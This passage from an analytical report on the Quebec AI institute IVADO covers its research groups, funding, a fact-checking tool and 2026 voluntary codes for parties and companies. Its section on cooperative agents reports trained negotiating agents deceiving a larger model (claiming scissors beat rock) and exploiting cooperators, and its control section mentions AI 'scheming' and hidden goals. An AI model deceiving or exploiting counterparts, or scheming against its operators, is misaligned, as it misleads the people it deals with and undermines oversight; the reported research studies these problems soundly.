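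| Molecules and materials | New antibiotics and safer battery materials |
| Environment | Biodiversity and climate change |
| Health systems | General-purpose models for Quebec's hospitals |
| Supply chains and mobility | Planning under uncertainty |
| Safety and alignment | Harmful behaviour, interpretability and interaction between AI agents |

The ten groups share the equivalent of six full-time staff and $30 million over seven years, about a quarter of the federal grant. That averages roughly $430,000 a year for each group, enough to support students and small projects but not to train very large models.

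The new regroupements largely continue earlier work. Under the first grant, IVADO funded five large projects, on biodiversity, human-centred AI, molecules, supply chains and health data. In four of the five, at least one project leader now co-leads a regroupement on a similar theme. In health and supply chains, all three project leaders do. This continuity spares experienced teams from starting again, but also gives some support to the critics' complaint that the same people keep receiving the money.

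The next funding round could bring in a few more researchers. IVADO (2026) has offered up to $20 million for 8 to 12 groups between March 2027 and February 2030. All ten themes must continue, and IVADO may add up to three. Each team must spend at least 10% of its budget on early-career researchers, and nobody may lead or co-lead more than one group. But IVADO "strongly supports" the continuation of successful collaborations, so existing teams have an advantage. Full proposals were due on 19 November 2026, and IVADO plans to announce its decisions on 5 February 2027.

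### People funded since 2023

The second grant is meant to create 48 professorships. IVADO added 21 professors in 2023 and 2024, and its *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025) announced that the new cohort would include more than 40. If hiring stays on course, the number hired will exceed the 27 professors IVADO had reported midway through the first grant.

There are fewer postdoctoral researchers. IVADO selected 11 projects in 2024 and had 21 fellows by May 2025 (IVADO, 2025). Their subjects include robotics, genetics, international law and pediatric medicine. Another four researchers received 18 months' salary to turn their doctoral work into companies, including one that uses drones to monitor tree plantations.

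IVADO has also kept up its partnership with Quebec's research fund. HEC Montréal's *IVADO announces the creation of six new research chairs in artificial intelligence* (2025) lists all five universities as hosts of the chairs. Since December 2024, Joé Martineau has held a separate chair at HEC that helps organisations handle the ethical problems AI raises.

IVADO hosts visiting researchers through a long-term visitor scheme and a series of thematic programmes. It organised the first programme, on large language models, with the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. IVADO's courses are mainly for people already in work. Most trainees in 2023-24 took a course tailored to their organisation, though IVADO gives the share as nearly 70% in one part of its annual report and nearly 84% in another. It also offered nine free online courses.

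The Scientist in Residence scheme places doctoral students in start-ups. In 2024, seven of the ten participating companies went on to hire their student, a kind of outcome IVADO rarely reports. Ten companies are too few to prove much, and some might have hired the student anyway.

International projects add to these numbers. IVADO's *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025) announced $3.3 million in funding with three federal research agencies for ten projects on generative AI and the safety of embedded AI (AI built into devices and machines). The work on embedded AI safety is close to DEEL's subject.

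### Teaching AI agents to cooperate

In October 2024, IVADO's safety group planned to study whether training could steer AI agents away from selfish behaviour when they negotiate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) reports such a study, carried out at Mila and Université de Montréal. Aaron Courville, who succeeded Bengio as IVADO's scientific director, is a co-author. The paper fits IVADO's programme closely, but that does not establish that IVADO funded it.

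They studied social dilemmas, in which each side gains by being selfish but both do badly if both are selfish. In one of their games, two agents split a pile of coins over several rounds. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends a message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, the game divides the pile in proportion to their demands. The agents do best in the long run if they are honest about their hands and let the winner take everything, because luck evens out over many rounds.

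Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that earn more than its average. A choice's "advantage" is the amount it earns above or below that average. Two agents trained this way were honest about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

The team's solution, Advantage Alignment, adds a second term to the training signal, which multiplies the other agent's current advantage by a running total of the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting more. Training therefore strengthens choices that also help the other agent when this total is positive, meaning the agent has been doing well, and choices that hurt the other agent when it is negative. The result resembles tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates with those who cooperate and punishes those who do not.

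The table shows average points per round, over eight training runs with a small language model. "Reciprocating" agents are those trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocating and reciprocating | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocating and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
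| Reciprocating and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Reciprocating agents gave up some of the benefits of full cooperation but lost far less to a greedy opponent. They also took some advantage of agents that always cooperated, which would be a fault if the cooperating party were a customer.

In another test, Piche and colleagues trained an agent to play against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to a low level of reasoning. The agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. An agent that trained against an opponent that reciprocated learned to cooperate instead.

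The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. The games had only two players, and training required access to the other agent's rewards, which a company would not normally have for a competitor's agent. The study provides strong evidence that ordinary training can make negotiating agents selfish, and its early results on how to prevent this are promising.

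### A fact-checking tool in the Senate

Veracity, a tool that assesses whether a claim is reliable, is much closer to everyday use. Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at Université de Montréal, co-directs the team behind it. In May 2026 the Canadian Senate added Veracity to the resources available to senators and their staff, according to IVADO's *Une IA transparente pour vérifier l'information* (2026).

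A user pastes a claim into the tool. A language model first draws on what it learned in training, then searches the web and gives more weight to sources with a higher credibility rating. It returns a score from 0 to 100%, an explanation and the list of sources. *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that recommended sharing a claim only if it scored above 60%. Godbout's team, which wants users to check for themselves, chose cautious wording, so the tool will call a claim "probably inaccurate" but never completely false.

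The team has acknowledged the tool's weaknesses. It runs on Meta's Llama 3.3, which the team adapted but does not control. Scores can vary slightly when someone submits the same claim twice. The credibility ratings are fixed, and the tool struggles with questions that depend on an unstated date. It also has fewer sources in French, a serious drawback for a bilingual parliament. In one demonstration, Wikipedia ranked first among the sources for a French claim that the tool had scored at 0%.

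Curtis and colleagues explained the design but gave no accuracy results. The Senate's decision shows that an institution found the tool useful, but not that its scores are right. A proper test would use claims in both languages that experts had already checked, and measure whether about 80% of those scoring 80% were true. Users can verify the displayed sources, but the written explanation deserves more caution, because IVADO's safety group lists when to trust a language model's explanations as an open problem.

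IVADO presents Veracity as a product of its regroupement on implementation and governance. But Curtis and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, thanked Mila, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme and a federal programme on digital citizenship for funding, and did not mention IVADO. IVADO may have supported later work on the tool, but it deserves at most part of the credit.

### How much concerns the control of advanced AI

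Most of R3AI is about making AI reliable, fair and useful. The loss of human control over very capable systems is a different problem, because a system can be accurate and unbiased and still pursue aims its operators did not intend. The federal description of the grant lists two obstacles, poor performance in unfamiliar conditions and the gap between AI and the social rules around it, but neither refers to loss of control.

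Only the safety and alignment group addresses loss of control directly, and mostly not as its main subject. IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment* warns of catastrophic harm and of future agents that deceive and manipulate people, but the group's first line of research is about "short-term harms", such as biased answers and web agents that attackers can exploit. Of the group's 12 listed projects, one is clearly about loss of control. In that project, David Krueger is trying to reproduce findings of AI "scheming", in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing another goal.

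Some of the other projects could also help. Better interpretability, for instance, might reveal an AI system's hidden goal. In the group's 2024 plans, Bengio asked how to estimate reliably whether a system was about to break a safety rule. Such an estimate would let operators block a dangerous action before it happened. The governance group also covers the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

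Even on a generous count, AI safety gets little of the money. If the ten groups share their budget equally, the safety group will receive about $3 million over seven years, or 2.4% of the federal grant. IVADO drew up its plan before the major language models appeared, which helps explain the small share, but it has kept the same ten themes for 2027 to 2030. No group may receive more than $1.95 million in that round, so a single safety group could get at most about a tenth of the round's funding. IVADO could exceed that only by giving one of the three new places to a second safety group.

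## 2026: advice to political parties, governments and companies

For most of its history, IVADO indirectly influenced how people used AI, through the researchers it funded and the professionals it trained. By 2026 it was also proposing rules of conduct, all of them voluntary. In August, four Quebec parties signed its code on AI in politics. Between late October and early December, it released guidance on intimate images, public purchasing and company boards, along with a study of young workers. Researchers also studied AI governance in a thematic semester, which included a September workshop announced in IVADO's *Adapter la gouvernance de l’IA à des enjeux sectoriels* (2026).

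### The code of conduct for parties

The code grew out of a project that IVADO began in spring 2024 with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that runs applied projects in responsible AI. They started by reviewing the scientific literature on AI and democracy (IVADO and CEIMIA, 2025). In February 2025, IVADO (2025) recommended four measures, including a code for parties, which had the practical advantage of needing no legislation. It also recommended that governments update their election rules, for instance by banning misleading AI content, and that election authorities have independent teams ready to deal with disruption caused by AI.

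Catherine Régis, Christian Gagné and Marc-Antoine Dilhac wrote the text. Régis is a law professor at Université de Montréal and directs social innovation and international policy at IVADO, Gagné is at Université Laval, and Dilhac led the Montreal Declaration. IVADO published the text in October 2025 and invited the leaders of all five major parties, including the Conservatives, to refine it (IVADO, 2025).

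The *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI* (2026) is the English version of IVADO and CEIMIA's code for political parties. Under the code, a party must have people's consent before its AI systems use their personal information to target messages at them. Recipients must be able to find out, in plain language, the general reasons they received a message. A party that relies on foreign AI suppliers or data brokers for its advertising must disclose this. Parties also promise not to use AI to deceive voters, make deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) meant to mislead, or create false social media accounts. A party's chatbot should direct people to official election information.

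The code requires parties to label an AI-generated message only if no human reviewed or approved it. Campaign staff normally approve what a party publishes, so a party could fill its advertising with AI-made video without having to label it. The parties also agree to help develop a standard label for AI-generated messages, but the code sets no deadline. The watermarks it requires confirm where a message came from but do not necessarily show voters that AI made it.

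IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposition de code de bonne conduite pour l’utilisation de l’IA* (2025), the French original, prohibits messages meant to deceive "and" manipulate, while the English version has "or", which covers more messages. In both versions, the ban depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely prove.

A party that breaks the code is supposed to remove the offending content immediately. In practice the party would have to judge itself, because the code sets no penalties and gives no outside body the power to rule on complaints. The parties propose a monitoring group to consider how to apply the principles, share security methods and think about changes to Quebec law, but the group would not be asked to investigate breaches. Élections Québec, the agency that runs provincial elections, would be a more credible judge, though it might need new legal powers. In pre-election research by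 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), more than 80% of Quebecers expected the agency to run the vote fairly.

### Who signed, and what they thought they had signed

On 24 March 2026 the National Assembly, Quebec's legislature, unanimously called on the parties represented in it to join the code "without delay", according to IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2026). The parties took another five months to join. One reason may be that no party wanted to restrain itself alone. On the day of the motion, La Presse reported that the Parti Québécois was ready to accept rules on AI if Éric Duhaime, the Conservative leader, did so too (article listed in Régis, Gagné and Dilhac, *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI*, 2025). The Parti Québécois signed without Duhaime.

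On 24 August, six weeks before the election, IVADO (2026) announced that the Coalition avenir Québec, the Quebec Liberal Party, the Parti Québécois and Québec solidaire had endorsed the code. Duhaime's Conservative Party of Quebec did not endorse it, Plante (2026) reported for a regional radio station in *Déceler l’intelligence artificielle dans la campagne électorale au Québec*.

The signatories disagreed about what the code required. Brigitte Legault, the Coalition's director, said her party had committed not to use AI during the campaign. Ruba Ghazal of Québec solidaire said all parties had agreed not to use it for electoral purposes. The code contains no such ban, and its introduction states that AI can benefit democracy. The Liberal leader, Charles Milliard, read it more accurately and asked for AI use in politics to be transparent, responsible and secure. Two of the four parties had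 therefore set themselves a much stricter standard than the code's. The monitoring group, if it met, would have no mandate to apply that stricter standard.

### The parties' conduct in the campaign

One well-documented case involved Éric Duhaime, the leader who had not signed. Four days before the vote, Quebecor's media outlets reported that the detection program Pangram had classed 62% of his book *Destination Autonomie* as machine-generated. The next day, Duhaime admitted using AI to structure his thoughts but said the ideas were all his own, according to MTL Blog's *Quebec Conservative Leader Éric Duhaime admits to using AI to write book* (2026). He had also used AI in campaign materials, for charts, a table of contents and the layout of the party's financial framework. Detection programs make mistakes, so the 62% figure is an estimate.

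The other party leaders joked about it. Even if Duhaime had signed the code, little of this would clearly have broken it. He said a human had supervised the work, and the code does not require a label on text that a person has approved.

Much less is known about the four signatories. Tolerance.ca's *L'IA dans la campagne électorale au Québec* (2026) introduced an article in which Régis and Amélie Côté, also of IVADO, wrote that AI in the campaign came more from citizens than from politicians. This is mildly reassuring about the parties, but it comes from one of the code's authors and dates from eleven days before the vote. It also means that the code covered the smaller part of the problem, since ordinary citizens had not signed it.

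After the election, Agence Science-Presse's *L'IA et les élections* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content had not had the impact people feared. Little of that can be credited to the code, because early analyses of the 2025 federal election, held before the code existed, had also suggested that AI content deceived few voters (Obvia, *Désinformation, microciblage et IA*, 2025). A bigger change may be in how voters inform themselves. Agence Science-Presse cites a McGill observatory's estimate that one in five Quebecers used AI during the campaign to compare parties and candidates. Most presumably asked general-purpose chatbots, which can get a party's position wrong and which the code doesn't cover.

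### Advice on purchasing, intimate images and company boards

IVADO, CEIMIA and Future Earth Canada, a sustainability research organisation, published 48 practices for buying AI on 18 November (IVADO, 2026). The practices are mainly for purchasing staff in public bodies and deal with environmental harms such as energy and water use, emissions and electronic waste. The first of their six steps is to define the need and ask whether it calls for AI, which could save more energy than any later choice of supplier. In later steps, buyers write their requirements into the tender documents, then measure and disclose how the system performs.

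The tender step could give this guide more force than most voluntary advice. A public body can ignore the guide, but if it writes a limit on energy use into a contract, the supplier has to comply. The guide encourages buyers to start with practices that achieve a lot for little effort, and ranks the practices in an appendix. Quebec's government gave feedback and sat on the advisory committee, so potential users helped shape the guide.

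The October report on intimate images covers sexual deepfakes and other images created or shared without the subject's consent. IVADO commissioned it from the Eon Institute, whose researchers compared Canadian and Mexican law and interviewed nine experts. IVADO's *Images intimes non consensuelles facilitées par l’IA* (2026) summarises the results. Canada changed its law in June 2026 but was still considering how to regulate platforms. Mexico's Ley Olimpia is a set of reforms against such images, but enforcement varies by state, and only 0.5% of complaints reach the courts.

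The Eon Institute recommended specialised training for police and the courts, faster removal of images and better support for survivors. It also urged the two countries to agree on minimum standards of responsibility for digital platforms. Nine interviews are enough to identify obstacles in two legal systems but not to show how common each is. The 0.5% figure nevertheless supports the report's main argument, that passing a law achieves little if nobody enforces it.

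The advice to company boards followed on 3 December. In 2026, 93% of the companies in the TSX 60, an index of 60 large Canadian companies, identified AI as a significant risk, up from 75% a year earlier. The share reporting direct board oversight of AI rose from 58% to 87%. Few explained what they were doing about the risks. IVADO's *Gouvernance de l’IA en entreprise* (2026) proposed that boards define what directors need to know about AI, improve directors' knowledge, and build AI into risk management and strategic decisions. It also called for clear policy from governments.

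### The study of young workers

The November study by IVADO and CRIMT, a research centre on globalisation and work, followed 26 people who already used AI at work and had up to ten years' experience. In summer 2026 they each kept a diary for one working week, and 25 of them also gave an interview.

In IVADO's *IA au travail* (2026), participants mostly saw AI as an assistant, not an immediate threat to their jobs. Their accounts suggested that they learned more when they asked for explanations, checked the answers and repeated the steps themselves. Routinely leaving the thinking to AI could reduce their chances to develop skills and judgement. AI did not always reduce their workload, because new tasks and higher expectations could take up the time it saved. CRIMT and IVADO recommended clear rules, training linked to actual tasks, and mentoring.

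IVADO acknowledged that the participants do not represent all young workers. The study also left out people who avoid AI or whose employers forbid it, and it relied on participants' own accounts of their learning. To find out whether AI slows the growth of skills, researchers would need to test similar workers with and without it over a much longer period.

### Who did the research, and who has used it

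| Publication | Source of the research or advice | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for parties | Three professors, after a literature review by IVADO and CEIMIA | Four parties signed |
| Intimate images | Eon Institute, commissioned by IVADO | None announced |
| Purchasing guide | CIRAIG, a research centre attached to Polytechnique Montréal and the Université du Québec à Montréal | None announced |
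| Young workers | CRIMT and IVADO, with money from the Future Skills Centre | None announced |
| Company boards | A panel discussion, with support from the Canada First fund | None announced |

The four later publications were at most six weeks old, so it is too early to conclude much from their lack of known users. It matters more that IVADO did not present any of the five publications as an output of the research groups it funds under R3AI. Its professors' expertise clearly contributed, but the advice is largely separate from the research that most of the grant funds.

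### Voluntary codes where the law is slow

Voluntary rules can be ready in time for an election. The four parties signed the code ten months after IVADO published it, while a new election law might well have missed the vote. The party in power could also write a law on political speech to suit itself, a risk that a voluntary code avoids. CEST's *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle pour l’intégrité électorale* (2026), an opinion from Quebec's public commission on ethics in science and technology, supports a voluntary code, though CEST also recommended assessing whether misleading practices needed regulation.

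The argument against voluntary codes is that temporary arrangements tend to last. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) pointed out that companies could apply the federal government's voluntary code for generative AI immediately. Two months later the federal AI bill lapsed, and at the end of 2026 IVADO found that company boards still had no clear national standards. Those who most need restraining are also the least likely to adopt a voluntary code. IRIS objected to the Montreal Declaration on the grounds that signing principles can improve a reputation while requiring little of the signatory. The party code is somewhat better in this respect, since a journalist can check whether a party has set up fake accounts.

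IVADO's own publications favour binding rules in two areas, misleading election content and the responsibilities of platforms. The code therefore makes most sense as a first step towards legislation, but it is uncertain whether legislation will follow. Hackfest's comparison of party platforms, *Élection québécoise 2026* (2026), found that Québec solidaire had promised a regulatory framework for AI in a single paragraph, with no agency or budget. The Conservatives, who never signed the code, entered the National Assembly after the election, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Arrivée du PCQ à l'Assemblée nationale* (2026).

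### IVADO's independence as an adviser

IVADO works with companies and relies on their contributions, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them. CAE and Cogeco, two of its founding industrial members, are listed companies with boards of the kind it was advising in December. IVADO also learns from this work how companies use AI, which helps it advise them. But its recommendations to boards, as it summarised them, are mild. They do not include a legal duty to oversee AI or a requirement to publish safeguards, although IVADO had noted that few companies explain theirs.

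The main safeguard is disclosure. IVADO named the funder, the panel and the editorial committee that approved the text, but announced no rule on conflicts of interest. Four of the five panellists were professors, and the fifth, Naïm Antaki, came from the law firm Gowling WLG. The committee was less independent than the panel. Régis sat on it after taking part in the panel, and Elissa Strome and Sophie Fallaha represented CIFAR and CEIMIA, which had helped to produce the publication. Nicole Janssen came from the AI company AltaML. The Government of Canada's *Plus d'organisations adoptent le code de conduite volontaire en matière d'IA* lists AltaML and Scale AI among the companies that signed the federal voluntary code.

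IVADO also has an interest in training, because it runs courses for organisations. The purchasing guide, the advice to boards and the young-workers study all recommend more training, and Réjean Roy, IVADO's director of training and knowledge mobilisation, spoke for it on all three. The recommendation is sensible, and the sums at stake are far smaller than in the overlap between advisers and beneficiaries that Colleret and Gingras found in 2020. IVADO could address most of the concern by publishing contributors' interests and asking a reviewer unconnected to the project to approve the text.
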